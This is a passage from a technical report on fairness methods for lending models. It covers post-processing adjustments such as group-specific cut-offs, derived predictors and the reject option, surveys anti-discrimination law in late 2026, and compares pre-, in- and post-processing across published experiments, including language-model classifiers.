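Laakom and colleagues say that balancing consistently reduces the gap "by an order of magnitude". With 2,500 examples, that is about right for the first two methods, but the third method's gap fell by only 7%. With 250 examples, the three gaps fell by between 17% and 42%. Balancing takes little effort and is worth trying, but it helped the first two methods much less when data were scarce, which is when the problem is worst.

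Very precise constraints can also fail because they leave many people's scores close to the cut-off. *Fair and Accurate Regression* found that this tended to happen when the gap in approval rates was limited directly instead of through a proxy. Small changes in the data can then reverse many decisions and reopen the gap. A cruder proxy like the covariance depends on how far people are from the boundary, so it may be less sensitive to such changes.

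Penalty methods can also fail on new data. In a second experiment, Kliachkin and colleagues compared five marital-status groups in Virginia. A penalty method met all its limits on the training data but eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on the test data. The result was also sensitive to the penalty's weight, which took extra work to tune.

Work from 2026 has not settled whether in-processing can guarantee fairness. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) aims to guarantee group criteria by building a constrained optimisation problem into the neural network. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) presents a method that reweights examples as it trains a series of simple models. The paper offers no formal guarantee about the final classifier and advises developers to check fairness in the setting where they will use the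 classifier.

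## Post-processing: adjusting scores and decisions after training

Post-processing adjusts a trained model's scores or decisions without changing the data or the model. The idea is older than research on fairness in machine learning. As *Classification* notes, Thorndike suggested meeting his 1971 criterion for fair tests by adjusting the cut-offs.

A lender needs the model's output for each applicant and, usually, the applicant's group to apply such an adjustment. To choose the adjustment, it also needs past cases that show how often each combination of output and group occurs, broken down by outcome if the criterion involves it. It does not need the features, the training data or any knowledge of how the model works, so it can correct a model it bought from another firm. Hardt and colleagues note that aggregate figures from the past cases are enough, which makes it easier to protect individual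 records.

### A lottery or a lower cut-off

In the lending example, the lender approves 56% of group a and 38% of group b. Suppose it wants to raise group b's rate to 56% but has only the model's yes-or-no decisions. It needs to approve 180 of the 620 people it refused in group b. Since it cannot tell these people apart, it can only approve each at random with probability 180/620, or about 0.29.

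Only 60 of the 620 would repay, so about 17 of the 180 would. Group b's positive predictive value falls from 63.2% to 46.0%, so more than half of its loans go to people who default. Two refused applicants with identical files may also get different decisions.

If the lender has the scores, it can instead lower group b's cut-off and approve the 180 highest-scoring people among those it refused. Suppose 36 of them would repay. The positive predictive value is then 276/560, or 49.3%. Even a perfect score could raise it only to 53.6%, because group b has 300 repayers. Lowering the cut-off is better than the lottery, and it gives applicants with identical files the same answer. Both adjustments violate separation, which held before.

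### Derived predictors

Hardt and colleagues worked out how best to adjust a trained model's output to satisfy separation. They call the result a derived predictor, a rule that uses only that output, the person's group and, if necessary, a random draw.

For a yes-or-no model and two groups, a rule that adjusts decisions using only the original decision and the group is defined by four approval probabilities, one for each combination of the two. The true and false positive rates and the expected loss from errors are all linear in these probabilities. Finding the rule that minimises this loss while satisfying separation is therefore a linear programme with four variables, which a computer can solve almost instantly.

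Suppose the lender's model satisfies predictive parity, as in an earlier variation on the example. It approves 480 repayers and 80 defaulters in group a, and 240 repayers and 40 defaulters in group b. The true positive rate is 80% in both groups, but the false positive rate is 20% in group a and 5.7% in group b.

For each group, the lender can keep the model's decisions, reverse them, approve everyone or refuse everyone.

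| Rule for group a | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refuse everyone | 0% | 0% |
| Keep the decisions | 20% | 80% |
| Reverse the decisions | 80% | 20% |
| Approve everyone | 100% | 100% |

On a graph of the two rates, these rules are the corners of a four-sided region, and the lender can reach any point inside it by choosing among them at random. Separation requires both groups to have the same two rates, so the chosen point must lie in both regions. Here group a's region lies entirely inside group b's, because the model predicts better in group b.

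If both kinds of error are equally costly, the best common point is group a's current one. To move group b there, the lender refuses 1 in 26 of the people it had approved and approves 2 in 13 of those it had refused. The adjustment satisfies separation, but the lender now approves 140 defaulters in group b instead of 40, while the number of repayers it approves there stays at 240.

The result can be even worse if defaults are expensive. Suppose a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns. With the original decisions, the lender earns the equivalent of 720 − 4 × 120 = 240 repaid loans. After the adjustment, it would lose the equivalent of 160, so the best derived predictor refuses everyone in both groups.

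### Using the score instead of the decision

With a score, the lender has more options because it can change the cut-off. An ROC curve shows a score's true and false positive rates at every possible cut-off. Each group has its own curve, and choosing randomly between cut-offs lets the lender also reach any point between the curve and the diagonal, where decisions are no better than chance.

For separation, the lender must choose a point under both curves. If the curves cross at a suitable point, a fixed cut-off for each group is enough. Otherwise, at least one group needs a randomised cut-off. Suppose the target is a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80%, and the score performs as follows in the group it predicts better.

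| Cut-off | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.70 | 10% | 70% |
| 0.60 | 20% | 85% |
| 0.50 | 30% | 90% |
| 0.70 or 0.50, chosen by a coin toss | 20% | 80% |

The lender meets the target by always approving applicants above 0.70, always rejecting those below 0.50, and tossing a coin for those in between. A fixed cut-off of 0.60 would approve more applicants who would repay without approving more who would default, but it would violate separation because the lender cannot match that result in the other group.

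Equal opportunity avoids this problem, because the lender can generally equalize true positive rates alone with one fixed cut-off per group.

### When adjusting the output is enough

Hardt and colleagues prove that a derived predictor can be the most accurate rule that satisfies separation if the score is Bayes optimal, meaning that it equals the true probability of repayment given the person's features and group. Post-processing such a score therefore need not be less accurate than building separation into training, even though it ignores the features.

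This holds because any rule that uses applicants' full files can be replaced by one that uses only score, group and chance. For each applicant, the new rule draws a random file from people with the same score and group and applies the old rule to that file. Since the score already contains everything the file reveals about repayment, the swap does not change how often each combination of group, outcome and decision occurs. The new rule therefore has the same error rates and expected loss as the old one. The argument works for any criterion that depends only on how often these combinations occur, including independence.

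Real scores are not perfect, but the loss from using a nearly optimal score is limited. If an error costs at most 1, the extra expected cost is at most

2√2 × d,

where d measures how far the score is from the optimal one. More precisely, d is the largest difference between the shares of people above any cut-off under the two scores, among people with the same group and outcome. If d is 0.02, the extra cost is at most 0.057. *Classification* reports a common belief that some standard models come close to the optimum on tables with many more rows than columns, in which case adjusting the cut-offs would be nearly optimal. Cruz and Hardt later tested how well this works in practice.

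#### A case where it fails

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, show how much can go wrong when the conditions do not hold. Suppose half of all applicants would repay, and group a contains 95% of the repayers and 5% of the defaulters. A good payment record is slightly less informative than group membership, since 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters have one, regardless of group.

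The most accurate yes-or-no rule approves everyone in group a and refuses everyone in group b, and it is wrong for 5% of people. Its decisions depend only on group membership, so post-processing can satisfy separation only by giving everyone the same chance of approval, which raises the error to 50%. Approving everyone with a good payment record would also satisfy separation, with an error of only 10%.

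The lender could have avoided this by keeping the score. Within each group, people with good payment records have higher scores, so a derived predictor could recover the rule based on those records. But Woodworth and colleagues show that even a score can fail if the model is limited to very few features, because training may select group membership and leave out the payment record.

They recommend limiting unfairness during training and then using fresh data for a final correction. The correction still depends on estimates that can require a lot of data to get right. To be 95% sure of distinguishing perfect separation from a gap of 10 percentage points, their guarantee would require about 69,000 applicants in a population like the one in the original lending example. Smaller samples may work in practice, because the guarantee covers the worst case.

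### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues applied their method to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. As in the earlier credit data, they counted serious lateness on any account as a default, and compared Asian, black, Hispanic and white people. They then calculated how much profit an imaginary lender would make under five strategies, assuming it makes money on people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

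| Strategy | Where the lender sets the cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---:|
| Maximum profit | For each group, where the chance of not defaulting is 82% | 100% |
| Single cut-off | For everyone, where the overall chance of not defaulting is 82% | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Where every group has the same true positive rate | 92.8% |
| Separation | Where every group has the same true and false positive rates, using lotteries | 80.2% |
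| Independence | Where every group has the same approval rate | 69.8% |

Ignoring race and using a single cut-off cost the lender almost nothing, but black people who would not default found it much harder to get a loan than others did. Requiring independence reversed this pattern. Equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of its profit, less than a quarter of the cost of independence.

Separation cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people, but the lender had to treat every group as if the scores were as poor as in the group where they predicted worst. This also made lending more cautious, so in every group, people who would not default found it slightly harder to get a loan. If the aim is to help creditworthy applicants, that is a strong argument for equal opportunity over separation.

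The profit figures are better for comparing the strategies than for predicting a bank's losses. A score of 620, a common cut-off for good loan terms, corresponded to an 18% chance of default on at least one account but only about a 2% chance of default on a new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure, default on any account, because it shows the differences between the criteria more clearly.

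*Classification* repeats the exercise with the 174,047 people who had both a score and a recorded outcome, comparing four strategies but leaving out equal opportunity. It gives no profit figures, partly because its six-to-one cost of default is arbitrary and partly because nobody could retrain the score from the published totals, which might make the losses look too large. At maximum profit, the true positive rate for Asian people was twice that for black people. Under independence, the false positive rate for black people was more than three times that for Asian people.

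### Reversing borderline decisions

Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, focus on cases near the cut-off. They assume that a biased decision maker first judges each applicant on merit, then adds a little for one group and subtracts a little for the other. These small adjustments change the decision only for borderline applicants.

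Their method therefore sets aside the model's decision when the score is within a distance η of 0.5. In this band, it gives the favourable outcome to members of the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable outcome to members of the other group. The name "reject option" refers to rejecting the model's decision, not the applicant.

With η = 0.05, applicants in the disadvantaged group need a score of 0.45 and everyone else needs 0.55. These cut-offs also equalized approval rates in the earlier example with evenly spread scores. The theory of bias gives a reason for moving the cut-offs, but a lender still has to choose η. Kamiran and colleagues suggest estimating it from unbiased data, if any exist, or asking an expert.

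They offer two other ways to select cases. One trains several models and reconsiders the applicants on whom the models disagree. The other adds situation testing, a procedure used in court that compares a person with similar people to see whether that person was treated differently.

Some of the gap between groups may have an acceptable explanation, as in the Berkeley admissions case. Kamiran and colleagues subtract this part from the total gap. For example, men may have a higher overall admission rate partly because 75% of men but only 25% of women apply to an easy programme, while the rest apply to a hard one.

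| Programme | Men admitted | Women admitted | Average of the two rates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Hard | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Both together | 50% | 20% | |

The overall gap is 30 percentage points. The different choices of programme explain 0.5 × 55 − 0.5 × 15 = 20 points, and the remaining 10 points are illegal discrimination in the paper's terminology. The method is meant to remove this part first. A court might not use "illegal" in the same way. An expert has to decide which explanations are acceptable.

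The assumption about borderline cases is plausible for past hiring decisions. It gives less support for changing loan decisions when the model predicts actual repayment, because repayment is not a decision maker's judgement.

### Keeping the score calibrated

Group-specific cut-offs leave the score itself unchanged, so a calibrated score stays calibrated. Sometimes people use the score directly, as when a judge reads it or a bank sets interest rates with it. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) examine how far error rates can be equalized across groups while the score stays calibrated.

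"On Fairness and Calibration" (Pleiss et al., 2017) defines error rates using average scores. In lending, a score should be high for people who repay and low for people who default, so one error rate is the average amount by which repayers' scores fall short of 1, and the other is the average score among defaulters. The paper proves that when groups have different repayment rates, an imperfect calibrated score can equalize only one of these error rates across groups, or one weighted sum of the two.

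One method makes the score less informative for the group with the lower error. It replaces the scores of some randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because people chosen at random repay at the base rate.

Suppose the base rates are 60% in group a and 30% in group b, and repayers have an average score of 0.80 in group a and 0.70 in group b. The lender can equalize these averages by replacing the scores of a random half of group a with 0.60.

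| Average score | Group a, before | Group a, after | Group b |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repayers | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Defaulters | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.13 |

The gap between repayers disappears, but the gap between defaulters nearly doubles. An applicant in group a with a 95% chance of repaying might also receive a score of 0.60 and lose a loan because of a random draw.

Even this is sometimes impossible. The two-value calibrated scores built from the original lending tables average 0.74 for repayers in group a and 0.52 for repayers in group b. Giving everyone in group a that group's base rate would lower its repayers' average only to 0.60, which is still above 0.52, so no amount of withholding can close the gap.

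In tests on real data, Pleiss and colleagues could equalize the error for high earners of both sexes in the Adult dataset, but the difference in error between low-earning men and women grew. On the COMPAS data, they could not equalize the error for black and white defendants who did not reoffend. The method required little change only on the heart disease data, where a weighted sum of the two errors was already similar for middle-aged and older people.

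Pleiss and colleagues object to their own method because it helps nobody in the group with the higher error and makes predictions worse for the other group. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) similarly argues that neither group would prefer the adjusted model, since one is indifferent and the other is worse off. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method can satisfy both conditions with fewer errors unless a better model is found. They suggest choosing between calibration and equal error rates, or collecting better data on the group with the higher error. Hardt and colleagues likewise recommend post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

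### Is a different cut-off unequal treatment?

A common objection to post-processing is that it openly treats people differently because of their group. If the cut-off is 0.55 for one group and 0.45 for another, two applicants who both score 0.50 can get opposite decisions, as in the earlier conflict with individual fairness.

One reply is that separate cut-offs could correct for cases where the same score corresponds to different chances in different groups, as COMPAS scores do for women and men. This does not apply when the score is calibrated by group, because the two applicants who score 0.50 are then equally likely to repay, as far as the lender can tell.

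Another reply is that the score may already depend on group membership. Suppose a model adds 0.10 to the score of everyone in group a because that group repays more often. A cut-off that is 0.10 higher for group a cancels the bonus, so the lender uses group membership only to stop it from affecting the decision. But if the score used only income, the same cut-offs would introduce a preference for the other group. Hardt and colleagues use two cases, much like Kilbertus's imaginary worlds, to show that we cannot tell from data on scores, groups and outcomes whether different cut-offs remove unequal treatment or create it.

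A lender can avoid post-processing and still apply different standards to different groups. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* shows that methods at all three stages can lead to the same group-specific cut-offs. A method that hides the attribute may instead favour people for having features typical of their group, like the long-haired applicants in the simulated hiring data. Someone who objects to different standards for equally creditworthy people should therefore object to the goal of equal rates, whichever method the lender uses. Post-processing at least makes the difference in standards easy to see and debate.

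### The law in late 2026

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which can arise from a neutral rule. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate against applicants on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. A lender that set a lower cut-off for one race would struggle to justify it under the act, even if the aim was to reduce a disparity. Kamiran and colleagues write that the law bars the use of sensitive attributes in training and prediction. Their method leaves these attributes out of the classifier but uses them in the correction afterwards.

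Federal agencies have meanwhile pulled back from enforcing disparate impact law. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped pursuing such claims in August. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, the rule that implements the 1974 act. Two organisations challenged the change in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to a press release from a group representing them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

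The government has also withdrawn support for special purpose credit programmes, which lenders design for underserved communities. The CFPB revoked its guidance on them in June (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*, 2026). In August seven agencies rescinded a 2022 document encouraging the programmes (Volkova, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*, 2026). American lenders therefore face less federal pressure to reduce disparities, and using group membership to do so remains legally risky.

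Article 10(5) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These conditions suit a one-time correction during training better than group-specific cut-offs, because a lender using such cut-offs needs to know every new applicant's group. Even when the Act permits processing the data, different cut-offs may still be unlawful under European rules against discrimination.

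## How the three kinds of method compare in experiments

Researchers have trained thousands of models to find out whether a lender that wants fairer decisions should intervene before, during or after training. Simple post-processing has done well in most recent comparisons, but its lead depends on what the researchers measured and on whether the lender may use group membership when it makes decisions.

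The stages overlap, which makes them harder to compare. Researchers usually classify reweighing and learned fair representations as pre-processing, although the weights from reweighing take effect during training and the method that learns fair representations also trains a predictor.

Surveys also differ in how many methods of each kind they count. Hort and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 341 publications. Benítez-Peña and colleagues report how many of these fell under each stage, and the counts add up to 391, so at least 25 publications appear under more than one stage. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, sorted 95 software engineering studies and found a very different mix.

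| Stage | 341 publications on reducing bias | 95 software engineering studies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pre-processing | 123 (36%) | 33 (35%) |
| In-processing | 212 (62%) | 30 (32%) |
| Post-processing | 56 (16%) | 45 (47%) |

Much of the difference probably comes from differing definitions of post-processing. Nepomuceno and Petrillo use the term for any study that deals with a model after training, even if it only tests or explains the model. Of their 95 studies, 75 look for bias and only 56 try to reduce it.

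### Early comparisons

In a broad 2019 comparison, *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Sorelle Friedler and other researchers found that results were sensitive to how they prepared the data and which people they assigned to the training and test sets. A method could therefore look good or bad for reasons unrelated to its design.

Some of this instability may have come from how researchers ran their experiments. *FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of the variation in earlier studies to a lack of tuning of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the number of trees in a model. How the data was cleaned also affected how well the interventions worked. For instance, discarding incomplete loan applications may remove more people from one group than from another.

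*Cascaded Debiasing* (2022) tested whether interventions at several stages work better together, using 60 combinations, nine fairness measures and four datasets. Combining interventions generally improved fairness and reduced predictive performance compared with using one, but adding another did not always improve fairness or reduce performance. Some combinations also made results worse for particular groups, especially the privileged group, and a measure of the gap between groups does not reveal this.

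### Unprocessing

In theory, adjusting the cut-offs of a nearly optimal score should be nearly the best way to achieve separation. Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested this on a large scale in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They argue that earlier comparisons made post-processing look worse than it is, for two reasons.

Suppose a neural network trained with a fairness constraint classifies 80% of people correctly, and its error rates differ by 4 percentage points between groups. A post-processed logistic regression classifies 78% correctly, with no difference in error rates. The neural network's higher accuracy may come from the type of model rather than the fairness method. The network also benefits from being allowed a 4-point gap, while post-processing software usually forced the gap to zero.

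Cruz and Hardt deal with the unequal gaps by letting post-processing aim for any chosen gap. They deal with the unequal models through a step called unprocessing, which takes a constrained model's scores and chooses the group-specific cut-offs that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how accurate the model's scores are without the constraint, so researchers can compare them with the scores of any other model.

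The table illustrates the procedure with invented figures.

| | Model A, trained without a constraint | Model B, trained with a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 82% accurate, 20-point gap | 80% accurate, 4-point gap |
| After unprocessing | 82% accurate, 20-point gap | 81% accurate, 15-point gap |
| After post-processing to a 4-point gap | 80.5% accurate, 4-point gap | 80% accurate, 4-point gap |

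At first, neither model is clearly better, because A is more accurate and B is fairer. Unprocessing shows that A has the better scores, and post-processing those scores gives a model that has the same gap as B but is more accurate.

For the main experiment, Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from a 2018 American census survey, including income, employment and health insurance. Each dataset had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records. They compared the four largest racial groups. They tested four standard types of model, alone and combined with two pre-processing and three in-processing methods. They trained 50 versions of each of the 20 pairings with different hyperparameters, or 1,000 models per task. Including further tests, one of them on medical survey data, they trained 11,000 models.

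For each task, they picked the single model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its cut-offs to produce a range of gaps. On new data, this model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness. The best of the other methods were the reductions approach and FairGBM, a constrained version of gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Learned fair representations could achieve small gaps, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

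Some constrained models were more accurate on new data than unconstrained ones. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may explain this, since the reductions approach took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting. Their procedure would select a constrained model if it had the best scores. In-processing can therefore help by producing better scores, but adjusting the cut-offs afterwards is at least as good a way to equalize error rates.

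These are strong results for large tabular datasets, where standard models probably come close to the best possible score. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and they considered only separation.

### Training on private synthetic data

In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) examined whether the ranking holds when the training data are distorted. A bank that cannot share its customers' records might release artificial records with similar statistical patterns. Differential privacy limits how much these can reveal about any one customer. It requires that including a customer's record changes the probability of any possible result by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.05, the factor is about 1.05. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, which can hide patterns in small groups.

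The researchers generated artificial versions of four datasets at 12 levels of privacy, with ε from 0.05 to 20. The datasets were Adult, COMPAS, incomes in Utah and a simulated population with built-in bias, with between 5,050 and 47,621 records each. The researchers trained three types of model on the artificial records, applied eight methods from the AIF360 toolkit and tested the results on real records. They repeated every experiment 20 times.

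Compared with no correction, the methods reduced the gap between groups in true positive rates by 11.9 percentage points on average and the gap in approval rates by 8.8 points. But the gap in overall accuracy grew by 2.0 points.

To compare the stages, Angelozzi and Arcolezi calculated how far each result was from perfect accuracy and perfect equality:

distance = √(½ × (1 − accuracy)² + ½ × gap²).

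They also used a version that replaced accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the positive predictive value and the true positive rate. In each run, they compared the best method from each stage. Post-processing beat pre-processing in 72.8% of comparisons and in-processing in 79.2%, with average leads of 0.020 and 0.029. These leads are substantial, because completely closing a 10-point gap for a model with 80% accuracy would reduce the distance by only 0.017.

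The comparison counted only the best method, chosen after the results were known, which is a choice no developer can make. It also left out the post-processing method that keeps scores calibrated, which had uneven results. Including that method could not have made post-processing look worse, but a developer who chose it might have been disappointed. The evidence therefore favours the reject option and the equalized odds adjustment more than post-processing as a whole.

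Post-processing also had an advantage because the researchers set its adjustments using real records. When they used artificial records instead, the same two methods still offered the best balance of fairness and performance. The ranking also stayed the same when they tried 25 combinations of settings for each in-processing method.

These results support Cruz and Hardt's findings on post-processing and on learned fair representations, which again achieved very small gaps but greatly reduced predictive performance. On COMPAS, learned fair representations sometimes left only one of the two outcomes in the training data, so no model could learn from it. Reweighing was the most reliable pre-processing method. The reductions approach performed worse than in the census experiments. Its randomised version produced modest improvements, and the version that tries a grid of multipliers had almost no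 effect.

### Language models and conventional methods

Some researchers have tried using large language models for these predictions. They describe each person in words, add examples with known outcomes and prompt the model for an answer. Choosing balanced examples is meant to make the answers fairer. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such strategies, using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with eight conventional methods applied to four types of model. It tested them on Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, each with two protected attributes, making six tasks.

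On average, the conventional methods had 48% smaller gaps in approval rates, 60% smaller gaps in true positive rates and 11% higher accuracy than the language models. Excluding just one task, the comparison by race on COMPAS, reduces the advantage in approval rates to about 31%. Four more advanced language models, including GPT-5, also did worse than the conventional methods on Adult, though newer models might do better.

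Earlier studies reported good results for language models, but their test sets had equal numbers of good and bad outcomes in every group. This makes base rates equal, which can hide a gap in approval rates. The 18-point gap in the original lending example, for instance, would disappear. When Li and colleagues switched from balanced test sets to the natural mix of people, the average gap in approval rates more than doubled.

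Fine-tuning the language model, which means training it further on all the available data, worked better than giving it examples. Fine-tuning still had no statistically significant fairness advantage over the conventional methods. Each run cost about $8 and took a little over an hour.

#### What the results imply about the stages

Li and colleagues report figures that can be used to compare the three stages, although they do not rank the stages. The table shows some of their results for women and men in the Adult dataset. The last column averages the gaps in true and false positive rates, ignoring their signs.

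| Method | Stage | Accuracy | Gap in approval rates (points) | Average gap in error rates (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No correction | – | 84.9% | 18.1 | 8.6 |
| Correlation tuning | Pre-processing | 84.5% | 13.3 | 3.7 |
| Adversarial debiasing | In-processing | 84.1% | 4.8 | 11.7 |
| Equalized odds adjustment | Post-processing | 82.6% | 10.5 | 2.6 |
| Reject option | Post-processing | 77.6% | 3.6 | 11.8 |

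The reject option ranks first at equalizing approval rates across groups but last at equalizing error rates, where it does worse than no correction. Adversarial debiasing shows the same pattern. This is expected when base rates differ, because independence (equal approval rates) then conflicts with separation (equal error rates). A ranking of methods is therefore of little use without the fairness criterion it is based on.

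Across all six tasks, the equalized odds adjustment reduced the average gap in error rates from 12.1 points to 2.5, while accuracy fell from 76.9% to 74.9%. Correlation tuning, which weakens the statistical link between the protected attribute and the outcome, reduced the gap nearly as much, to 3.6 points, while accuracy fell only to 76.8%. This result seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt.

However, this comparison has one of the faults Cruz and Hardt describe, because the equalized odds adjustment aims for a gap of zero and correlation tuning does not. The adjustment also works on yes-or-no decisions and changes some of them at random, while Cruz and Hardt moved score cut-offs. A score-based adjustment that allowed a gap of 3.6 points might have matched correlation tuning. Still, the results show that the version of post-processing in a widely used toolkit can be a poor choice.

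### The best possible trade-off

Wilms and Heitz approached the question mathematically. If we plot every possible decision rule by its benefit to the lender and the gap it leaves between groups, the best rules form a Pareto frontier, where reducing the gap further means giving up some benefit. They prove that every rule on the frontier applies a cut-off, which may differ between groups, to people's true probabilities of a good outcome. The frontier is the same for pre-, in- and post-processing, which fits the earlier proof that all three can lead to the same group-specific cut-offs.

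The theorem covers many measures, including gaps in approval rates or true positive rates, but only one at a time. It therefore does not cover separation, which Cruz and Hardt tested.

A rule on the frontier can still be hard to defend. In one simulated example, a favourable decision harms people with a bad outcome as much as it benefits those with a good one. To make the average benefit nearly equal between groups, the best rules lowered the better-off group's benefit by refusing its most promising members and approving the rest.

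Wilms and Heitz also trained a logistic regression on 5,000 people from Adult, tried 10,000 pairs of cut-offs on another 40,222, and compared the best pairs with an in-processing algorithm that did not use the protected attribute. The cut-offs gave a clearly better balance of accuracy and equal approval rates. Part of this advantage did not come from access to the attribute, because the cut-offs were more accurate even when neither approach was set to reduce the gap in approval rates. When the in-processing algorithm did reduce the gap to 5 points, it in effect used a different cut-off for each group, even without access to the attribute.

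This agrees with the earlier results but adds only one dataset and one competing method. Wilms and Heitz also chose the best pairs using the test data, which slightly favours their approach.

### What else affects the rankings

These experiments do not show which method would be best for a lender that is not allowed to use the protected attribute in its decisions, because it cannot adopt the group-specific cut-offs that did so well. Such a lender needs a comparison restricted to methods it can legally use, such as those that need the attribute only in training.

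The results also depend on the base model. When Angelozzi and Arcolezi used logistic regression on Adult, several corrections appeared to reduce performance as measured by accuracy. Much of that loss disappeared when they used F1 score instead, because the corrected models missed fewer high earners.

Many benchmarks also use the same few old datasets. Of the 95 studies that Nepomuceno and Petrillo reviewed, 48 used Adult, 37 used German Credit, whose sex variable is unreliable, and 30 used COMPAS. All three of the 2026 comparisons used Adult, which dates from 1994. A method that does well on these datasets may have been designed with them in mind.

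Small datasets make it hard to tell good methods apart. Li and colleagues tested each COMPAS model on about 1,200 people. If such a test set included 300 people with a good outcome in each group, and the model approved about half of them, chance alone would typically move the measured gap in true positive rates by about 4 percentage points. Li and colleagues averaged only three runs, so differences of 1 or 2 points between methods on COMPAS may be due to chance. The census datasets that Cruz and Hardt used are large enough to avoid this problem.

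### Decisions that change when the model is retrained

Averages over many runs can rank methods reliably and still hide unstable decisions about individuals. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper and colleagues (2023) studied how predictions change when a developer trains the same type of model on different samples of the data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that includes the same research, reports that predictions about some people varied so much that the decisions were effectively arbitrary.

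The researchers measure this with self-consistency, the chance that two of these models agree about a person. If 90 of 100 models would approve an applicant, two models picked at random agree about 82% of the time. If 50 would approve and 50 would refuse, two picked at random agree about half the time.

Group measures can entirely miss differences in how models treat individuals. Suppose two models each approve half of both groups and have identical error rates, but one applicant in five would get a loan from one model and a refusal from the other. A benchmark based on these measures would give both models the same result.

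Cooper and colleagues propose training many models, combining their predictions and making no prediction when the models disagree too much. Someone then has to decide those cases another way. The method did reasonably well on fairness and accuracy, but they think arbitrariness is so common that it is "arguably unreasonable to assign these metrics much value in practice". That seems too pessimistic for comparisons of methods, since an average over 20 runs can still show which method produces smaller gaps. But arbitrariness is a serious objection to using a single test result as evidence that a lender treats its applicants fairly.

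### Individual fairness is rarely measured

None of the main comparisons above ranks methods by whether they treat similar people similarly. Nepomuceno and Petrillo found that, of the 95 studies they reviewed, 56 dealt with group fairness and 36 with individual fairness, but those 36 had no standard way to measure it. The four most common types of measure in the review all compare groups and each appears in at least 13 studies, while counterfactual fairness appears in two.

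Measuring individual fairness could change the rankings, because the random changes and group-specific cut-offs used in post-processing can lead to different decisions for similar people. A benchmark that included individual fairness would first have to choose a similarity metric, and the rankings could depend on that choice.
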